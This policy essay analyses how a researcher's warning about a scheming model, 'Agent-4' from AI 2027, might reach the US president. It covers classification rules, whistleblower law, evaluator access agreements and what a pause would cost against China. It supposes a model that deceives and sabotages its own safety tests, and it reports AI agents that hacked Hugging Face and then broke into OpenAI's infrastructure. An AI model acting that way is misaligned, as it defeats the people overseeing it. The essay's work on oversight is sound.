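Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic rules for classified information. It defines three levels by the harm a leak could be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

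To read classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that an official has decided that the person requires the information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance for one project therefore gives an engineer no right to see another project.

Some information is kept in compartments, closed groups whose cleared members may not share it with anyone outside. Agencies use them to protect intelligence sources and methods. A few senior officials can also create special access programs when they judge the ordinary rules are not enough, and they must keep the number of people admitted small. The Pentagon normally reports its special access programs to the defense committees in Congress. For the most sensitive ones, the secretary of defense can leave details out of the report and give them only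 to each committee's chair and senior minority-party member.

The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. OpenBrain's memo about its own model would therefore start out as a trade secret. It could become classified if the company wrote it under a government contract, or if it revealed what an agency was doing with the model. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. People with security clearances can challenge a classification they think is wrong, but only if they know about it.

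Nuclear information follows a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on their use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. People call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it is created, even by a physicist working alone without government documents. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional when it applies to private work.

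No such rule covers AI. If Congress passed one, a researcher's discovery that a model was scheming might be classified as soon as she made it, even before she told her manager.

### What is known of classified work with AI companies

AI companies already supply models for secret work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security agencies, available only to people who work in classified settings. It said these versions refused less often when handling classified material, so a researcher who tests the public model is testing a somewhat different system. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic's work for the Pentagon ended in a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

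The government has since sought both wider use of AI and more testing of it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum that directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. An executive order the same month asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what such models can do. By late July, the White House had shared draft standards with the leading companies but not with the public, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

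Like the British agreement in *AI 2027*, the review applies only before a release, so it could miss a model like Agent-4.

An AI developer can learn little from a classified evaluation of its own model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results, and it said in 2025 that the agency gives it only high-level measurements and guidance. This secrecy is sensible when the test questions could help someone build a bomb, but it means the people who train the model have to act on a summary of evidence they can't examine. A president who received a warning from an AI laboratory would be in much the same position.

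### One warning, from a researcher to the president

Suppose a researcher at a company like OpenBrain finds that her probes flag deception whenever a model works on network security. An intelligence agency is using a version of the same model for cyber operations. The researcher has no clearance for that project and may not know it exists. She can't check whether the model behaves the same way there, so her memo describes the problem only in a research tool, though the version used as a weapon may have it too.

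The company's cleared liaison sends the memo to the officer who runs the agency's project. The officer understands networks but not probes. He reads that the detectors sometimes give false alarms and that another test was inconclusive, but he can't tell whether these are serious doubts or the usual caveats. He would like a second opinion, but most of the people who could give one work at universities, nonprofits or rival companies, and getting a Top Secret clearance often takes many months. The executive order lets the head of an agency share secrets with uncleared people in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country, but someone would first have to decide that a few odd probe readings were such an emergency.

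The project's sponsor, a senior official whose operations depend on the model, then edits the summary for the White House. The researcher's estimate of a one-in-three chance that the model is sabotaging its own safety tests might become a line about anomalous results that the company is addressing. The sponsor could do this without being dishonest, because he knows what the agency would lose without the model and has heard about the danger at third hand. The president can see any secret he asks for, but he has to know there is something to ask about.

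Small losses add up over a chain like this. If the warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of four stages in recognisable form, it has only a 41% chance of getting through all four (0.8⁴). If there were a second, independent route that was equally unreliable, the chance of at least one version arriving would rise to 65%.

The same numbers affect how much silence should reassure a president. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and that nobody sends warnings about safe models. If 95% of real warnings reached him, hearing nothing should lower his estimate to about 0.3%. If only 41% did, it should lower it to about 3%. In that second case, a president who assumed that his staff would almost certainly have told him about a serious problem would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten.

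### The flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

Some Soviet engineers knew about a dangerous flaw in the RBMK reactor more than two years before one exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. To shut the reactor down in an emergency, operators pressed a button that drove neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above. A length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, hung beneath each rod. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the rod's channel, so for the first few seconds the emergency shutdown could increase the power in the lower part of the core. The reactor's power also tended to rise as its cooling water turned to steam.

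There had been two clear signs of trouble. In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant damaged fuel in a reactor of the same type and showed how hard that type could be to control at low power. The secretive ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons ran Leningrad, while the energy ministry ran Chernobyl, and Chernobyl's staff did not learn what had caused the accident. Then in late 1983 engineers measured the rod effect during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded.

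The reactor's chief designer told the other RBMK plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but he never imposed the limit. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, concluded that people had apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

They occurred on the night of 26 April 1986, when the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods for a test. Their instructions required a minimum number in the core, but described this mainly as a way to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had explained that pressing the emergency button below that minimum might make things worse. They pressed it, the power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds. That August, Soviet officials told a conference in Vienna that the operators were mainly to blame. The agency's advisers largely accepted this until INSAG-7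 shifted much of the responsibility to the design.

Secrecy was only part of the problem. A warning of sorts went out in 1983, and the designers who understood it best did not pursue it. But operators who knew what the button could do would have had a much stronger reason to obey the rule about the rods. The flaw was also fixable, since the Soviet authorities altered the rods after the disaster and required operators to keep far more of them in the core. Likewise, the people who run Agent-4 each day might need the warning as much as the president would, and might be even less likely to receive it.

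### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard addressed his 1945 warning to the president, but it did not reach him. Szilard, a physicist at the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, had helped persuade the American government to start work on the atomic bomb. In May he and two colleagues tried to see President Truman, whose staff sent them to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. As Szilard remembered the meeting, Byrnes thought that possessing and demonstrating the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable in Europe.

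Szilard wrote a petition to Truman, the final version of which was dated 17 July. It asked him not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to consider the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed it. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, would not let it circulate there.

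The signers followed the secrecy rules, so they had to send the petition through the organisation that was building the bomb. Szilard gave it on 19 July to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols on 24 July, and Nichols sent it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, the next day. Groves kept it until 1 August, then forwarded it to the office of the war secretary, Henry Stimson, where it was filed. Truman was still abroad after the Potsdam conference, and there is no sign that he ever saw it. The order to use the bomb had gone out on 25 July, and the United States dropped the first one on Hiroshima on 6 August.

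Compton had attached a note with the results of a poll of 150 Chicago scientists. The most popular option, chosen by 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Compton wrote that he preferred this option too. A "military demonstration" could mean anything from a blast over empty ground to the destruction of a city, so an official who read only the note might well have concluded that the scientists supported the existing plan. After Hiroshima, Szilard asked to publish the petition, and the army told him that it was secret.

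Groves was much like the sponsor in the example above. He wanted to use the bomb, he controlled the channel, and he distrusted Szilard enough to have agents follow him. But better delivery of the petition would probably not have changed the decision. Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists had advised Stimson in June that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Byrnes had heard Szilard in person and disagreed. The petition also made a moral and political argument about a weapon that worked as intended. A memo about Agent-4 would contain facts the president did not have, so losing it could matter more.

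### What a worried employee may legally do

Federal law gives employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors a way to report secret problems without leaking them. These employees could include an AI company's engineers working on an intelligence contract. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. This can be a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

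Three weeks, though quick for a government, is slow when leaders have days or weeks to act. An official who wanted to withhold the report could also call the decision to keep using Agent-4 a matter of policy. Agency heads have not always passed reports on. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, even though the inspector general had found it urgent and credible.

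California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI companies whether or not they work with the government. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to a manager, a federal authority or California's attorney general. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, and a model evading its developer's control can qualify. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law would therefore apply to Agent-4 even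 before OpenBrain released it.

The law would help much less if the danger lay in a classified project. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a state law can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets. The law might not protect an engineer outside the safety team who noticed something alarming.

Ordinary whistleblower laws have a different weakness, which is that they protect people who report violations, while the risks that worry AI employees may not be illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a 2024 open letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who were worried about risks that broke no law. Kokotajlo, who signed, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to promise never to criticise the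 company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would partly close this gap. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November and will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have won both chambers, so Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship. However, the bill has supporters in both parties,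 and someone could reintroduce it.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might hesitate to pass on warnings in the meantime. In early October the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three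 warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Either way, SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who took a warning to METR, thinking it the best judge, would run a legal risk that they could avoid by calling the attorney general instead.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

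Outside evaluators could be the second, independent route to the president if companies let them see enough. In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted that evaluators often had little time and limited access to models and information. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

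The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer was more open, but OpenAI set the terms. The Indian Express, carrying a New York Times article, reported that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The company invited them for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. It limited them mainly to the week of the attack, although the episode had lasted two months. The summary reprinted in METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* lists other exclusions, including the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. Shlegeris, whose colleague took part, thought the break-in probably mattered more for understanding how serious the incident was.

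Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the researchers' last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The researchers learned on their final day how the agents had organised themselves, so two days would not have been enough to find this out.

OpenAI's formal control over the report seems to have done little harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and readers can't see where writers have softened a passage the way they can see a redaction. The two groups told Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in had influenced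 their judgement.

In September Amodei promised that embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access to a company, would be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports.

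Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the more generous of the agreements that followed. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

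OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

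| | METR at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside team | 3 people, 6 days | 6 people | 6 people, 4 months |
| Main limits | Mostly one week of events; logs readable only on site | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed questions, models and periods; approved staff |
| Company's control over publication | Redactions | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, requests for delay, confirmation of staff statements |

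The limit on talking to staff could matter most in a case like Agent-4's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. A worried researcher therefore could not approach Apollo privately, which an independent route is meant to allow. Assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

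Under Anthropic's terms, a METR researcher could talk to a worried employee but could not see customer data, including data from government agencies that use Claude. To learn what the model was doing at an agency, METR's team would have to hold security clearances and have a need to know. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leading AI executives signed in September, supports independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. Amodei now wants legislation that would include embedded evaluators. A law could set minimum terms, so that companies no longer decided how closely outsiders examined them.

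### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary for a pause to work. A company can stop a model from being used only while it controls the weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. A theft would also shorten the American lead and make leaders more reluctant to stop. Anthropic also keeps some of its safety work private. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the company's argument that some details could help malicious users, while others, such as how much computing power it has, are commercially sensitive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies.

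This is a better reason to protect weights and designs than to hide warnings. OpenBrain's safety team could report the result of its noise test without revealing how to build Agent-4. But warnings can't always be separated from technical secrets so easily. Reuters' sources said the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, points out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

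Employees may also tell an assessor more if they know their words won't appear in a report, which is a point in favour of Apollo's terms. They may also write less down if they expect a court to read it. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company's lawyers might respond to such a case by discouraging frank memos.

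Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. American examiners keep most of their findings confidential, partly so that bankers will be open with them. The public can tolerate this because the examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such power over Anthropic. If Anthropic ignored its advice, METR's main recourse would be to publish, so a redaction weakens its position more than it would weaken a regulator's.

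The best argument for secrecy is that it could shorten the chain. A cleared official working inside the laboratory could hear the researcher's evidence directly, ask her what the probe results meant and call the White House that evening. If the warning then had to pass through only one stage instead of four, its chance of arriving would be 80% rather than 41%. The official could also tell her about the classified uses she needed to check. OpenAI has said its cleared safety researchers will be involved in its Pentagon deployment, and their involvement might remove the first break in the chain.

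Much would depend on whom the official worked for. Unlike someone who reported separately to the president, an official from the agency that relied on the model would have the sponsor's reasons to play down the warning. Groves could also communicate directly with his laboratories, and he used that access to delay Szilard's petition for a week.

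## What a pause would cost against China

A president who believed a warning would still want to know how much of the American lead a pause would use up. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so they might slow down if American developers stopped. People in Washington often assume instead that China gains a month for every month the United States loses, which would be true if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed.

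### How far behind China is

The most thorough estimate of the American lead comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single capability score for each model. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculated how long ago an American model had first surpassed the best Chinese model's score. The gap averaged seven months. It was never less than four months, and it reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. The data end in December 2025.

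Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ, even for the same model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cited a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality.

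Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this isn't strictly a comparison between countries. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported. By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

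Seven months is still a reasonable central estimate of the American lead in public models. The lead in unreleased models is probably longer, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, added two months for this reason. The adjustment applies to cases like Agent-4, which OpenBrain has not released when the committee votes.

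These figures all show how long ago American developers were where Chinese developers are now, but a president would need to know how long China will take to reach the current American level. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, so they might need more than seven months to reach it, though copying could get them there sooner. A single number also hides differences between tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced in July, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests in Moonshot's own published results.

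### What seven months is worth

METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In November it estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows almost fourfold in seven months. If the best American model could complete 24-hour tasks, a Chinese model seven months behind could complete tasks of about six hours. A six-week delay would matter much less, since task length grows about 30% in that time.

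The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites METR's January estimate that the length of tasks AI models can manage doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a model seven months behind could manage tasks half as long as the leading model could. Now it can manage tasks only about a quarter as long, so leaders have some reason to value each month more than they did a year ago. However, the figures mostly concern software work, and a fourfold difference in task length need not mean a fourfold difference in military power.

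It is less clear whether China is gaining ground. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But METR's newer figure suggests that the leading closed models are improving at least as fast as Mozilla thought open ones were.

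Recursive self-improvement could make each month of research far more valuable. If the task length doubled every month, six weeks of research would multiply it by 2.6 instead of 1.3. A seven-month lead would then amount to a factor of 128, though a six-week pause would still use up only a fifth of those months. Leaders might fear giving up so large an improvement even temporarily, especially if they thought a rival was about to reach the same stage. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week with Agent-4, so it would lose six years' worth by stopping all research for six weeks. It would lose only about half that by going back to Agent-3.

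### How much China gains by following

The American lead in AI is smaller than the country's advantage in computing power would predict. ChinaTalk describes an IFP estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes most of the gap between that and the measured lead to Chinese copying, which it estimates shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

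The main method of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their computing power to train models by trial and error, for instance on hard mathematics problems. A Chinese developer can skip much of that work by training on the answers. In one experiment, DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

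Other estimates of the benefit are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. In a 2026 policy report, IFP worked from a smaller American advantage in computing power, about tenfold, and a current lead of about eight months, and thought that countering distillation could add roughly seven more months. The seven-month figure came from the American AI industry, which wants the government's help against copying and so has a reason to make the problem look large.

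The size of the American advantage in computing power is less certain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that China would be three to six months behind even though the United States had five times as much computing power. One reason it gave was that each country's chips are divided among many companies.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A Chinese developer can wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less money. It can also learn from published research, hire people who know an American company's methods or benefit from stolen secrets. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven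 months of its release, although its developers had published only limited information.

Some Chinese executives think that following the leaders in AI has drawbacks. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to truly overtake the leaders. DeepSeek's founder similarly warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. If they are right, an American pause would leave Chinese companies close to the frontier but with less experience of original research.

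Chinese developers don't only follow, so the comparison with cycling has limits. Hindustan Times notes that much of their progress is homegrown and that more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. DeepSeek has invented techniques that make models cheaper to run. But ChinaTalk argues that American laboratories can copy these inventions too, and that companies with more computing power can test more ideas of their own.

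### The cost of a six-week pause

If Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, a six-week American pause would reduce the lead by about a fifth, from seven months to 5.6.

The cost is lower if Chinese developers depend on American progress. Suppose that China is seven months behind but would be 14 months behind if it could not follow, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate. Suppose also that following always recovers half of whatever the gap would otherwise be. A six-week pause would reduce the underlying gap from 14 months to 12.6, and the actual lead from seven months to 6.3. The pause would then cost a tenth of the lead instead of a fifth. The same assumptions give these results for longer pauses:

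| Length of American pause | Lead left if China does not slow | Lead left if following recovers half the gap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 weeks | 5.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 12 months | China 5 months ahead | 1 month |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that American models become less useful to China as China catches up. If copying were instead worth a fixed seven months until China caught up, the middle column would be right even though China relied on copying.

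A pause might also take months to slow Chinese developers. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents usually appear four to six months after an American advance, so when a pause began, Chinese developers would still have several months of American work to learn from. The American lead would probably shrink at nearly the full rate at first, then partly recover once Chinese developers reached the point where they would have started learning from the next American models. If the suspect model were still secret, like Agent-4, Chinese developers could not have been distilling it, so shelving it would slow them only by delaying later models that the company would have released.

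A pause by one company could shorten the American lead by less than six weeks, even if China carried on at full speed. If another American company were a month behind and kept going, it would catch up in a month, so the United States would lose one month at most. The pausing company would still fall behind its American rival, which its chief executive might find harder to accept than a slightly shorter national lead. Having a second company close behind would not limit the loss if the warning applied to every American developer's training methods.

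The threshold rule depends on how much the pause raises the chance that China takes the lead. Reducing the American lead from seven months to 5.6 should raise that chance only slightly, unless the leader thinks a few weeks will decide the race or doubts that the pause would end on time.

### Limits on computing power

Instead of stopping, the United States could limit the computing power companies use to develop new models, or limit their use of AI to do the research. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

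Giving up some computing power would shorten the American lead only moderately, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. IFP's figure of a sixteenfold American advantage amounts to four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it provides about 3.25 months of the 13-month lead. American companies that gave up half their computing power would therefore lead by 9.75 months before copying and about 4.9 months after it. If they gave up three-quarters, they would still lead by about 3.25 months after copying. These losses occur only once if both countries' computing power then grows at the same rate, whereas an open-ended pause shortens the lead every month.

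Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that an advantage in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because not every extra experiment helps, he thinks the American laboratory would do research only about 1.9 times as fast if its models were no better than the Chinese ones. It could therefore use up some of its lead on safety work and still match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power.

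The United States could also run more AI systems. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI workers or military systems, and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. In Parrack's view, this advantage would protect the United States even if the two countries' models were about equally good. It would be less reassuring to leaders who expected one superintelligence to defeat any number of weaker systems.

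But China might pool its computing power while American companies couldn't. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The president could try to combine the American companies' computing power too, as he does in *AI 2027*, but a limit on research would be much easier to announce than a merger.

Export controls might also fail. IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. China narrows the difference through approved purchases of American chips, smuggling, foreign chip factories and rented data centres. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced American chips in Thailand. An American limit on chips used for research could weaken the controls further. While chips are scarce, selling one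 to China leaves one fewer for American companies. If those companies were allowed to use fewer, chipmakers would have a stronger case for selling the rest abroad.

Theft could erase the lead more quickly. IFP thinks well-resourced state hackers can already steal model weights, so a longer lead might not protect the United States for long. Parrack sees this as a reason to slow down, since companies could use the time to improve their security. He adds that a slower pace might lose little time overall if it prevented accidents, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. But an executive who had just lost part of his lead might prefer to use the time to regain it instead of improving security.

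The calculation about halving computing power also relies on past trends. If AI systems start to do most of the research, a limit could slow progress more than those trends suggest, because a company with slower research would have weaker AI researchers for the next round of work. Chinese developers would have the same problem because they have fewer chips. But the American disadvantage would grow if Chinese developers continued self-improvement after American developers had agreed to limit it.

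### Delays in releasing models

A company could also keep developing a model but test it for longer before releasing it. This would give up less of the American lead over China and, according to ChinaTalk, might even increase it. If distillation and similar methods save Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from while research inside the American companies continues.

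The main objection to delaying a release is that it would do nothing about a model like Agent-4, which is dangerous because of its use inside the company. ChinaTalk itself says that a release delay is not pacing, because capabilities keep growing at the same rate. A company would lose the least ground to China with this kind of delay, but it is also the least useful response to a warning about misalignment.

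Chinese developers could also follow American companies by hiring researchers, stealing secrets or working from hints about what had succeeded. Delays would cost American companies revenue as well, though ChinaTalk points out that their customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese models.

The benefit of a delay also depends on how much Chinese developers can still copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs that someone is harvesting answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic thinks these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. If these defences last, delaying a release would deprive Chinese developers of little more, because they would already be able to copy less.

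They may not last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell customers' conversations as training data. When a model writes software, the customer can still see the code and most of the model's actions, so a Chinese developer can train on those even without the model's hidden reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories have kept closest to American ones in coding. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

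Successful defences against copying would lengthen America's lead but also make China less likely to slow down when America did. Under the assumptions in the table, a China that could no longer copy anything would eventually be 14 months behind, and an American pause would not slow it. A six-week pause would then shorten the lead by the full six weeks, which is still only a tenth of 14 months.

Delays could also cause political trouble, because the public would compare new Chinese models with older American ones. Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard in July, and NDTV reported that David Sacks argued the latest developments showed the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. A president who supported release delays might have to explain why China appeared to be winning while the best American models were still unreleased.

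### Whether China would press on

Chinese officials reacted badly to the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry as saying that "confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder international efforts to govern AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. He thought that Beijing, having spent years catching up, would not endanger a technology it considered central to its sovereignty.

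China had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted its cooperation but also wanted to maximize the democracies' lead and keep restricting China's supply of chips. A government could reject that offer and still accept a joint pause on more equal terms. The refusal is weak evidence about what Beijing would do if both countries faced the same warning, and even weaker evidence about what it would do if the United States stopped first.

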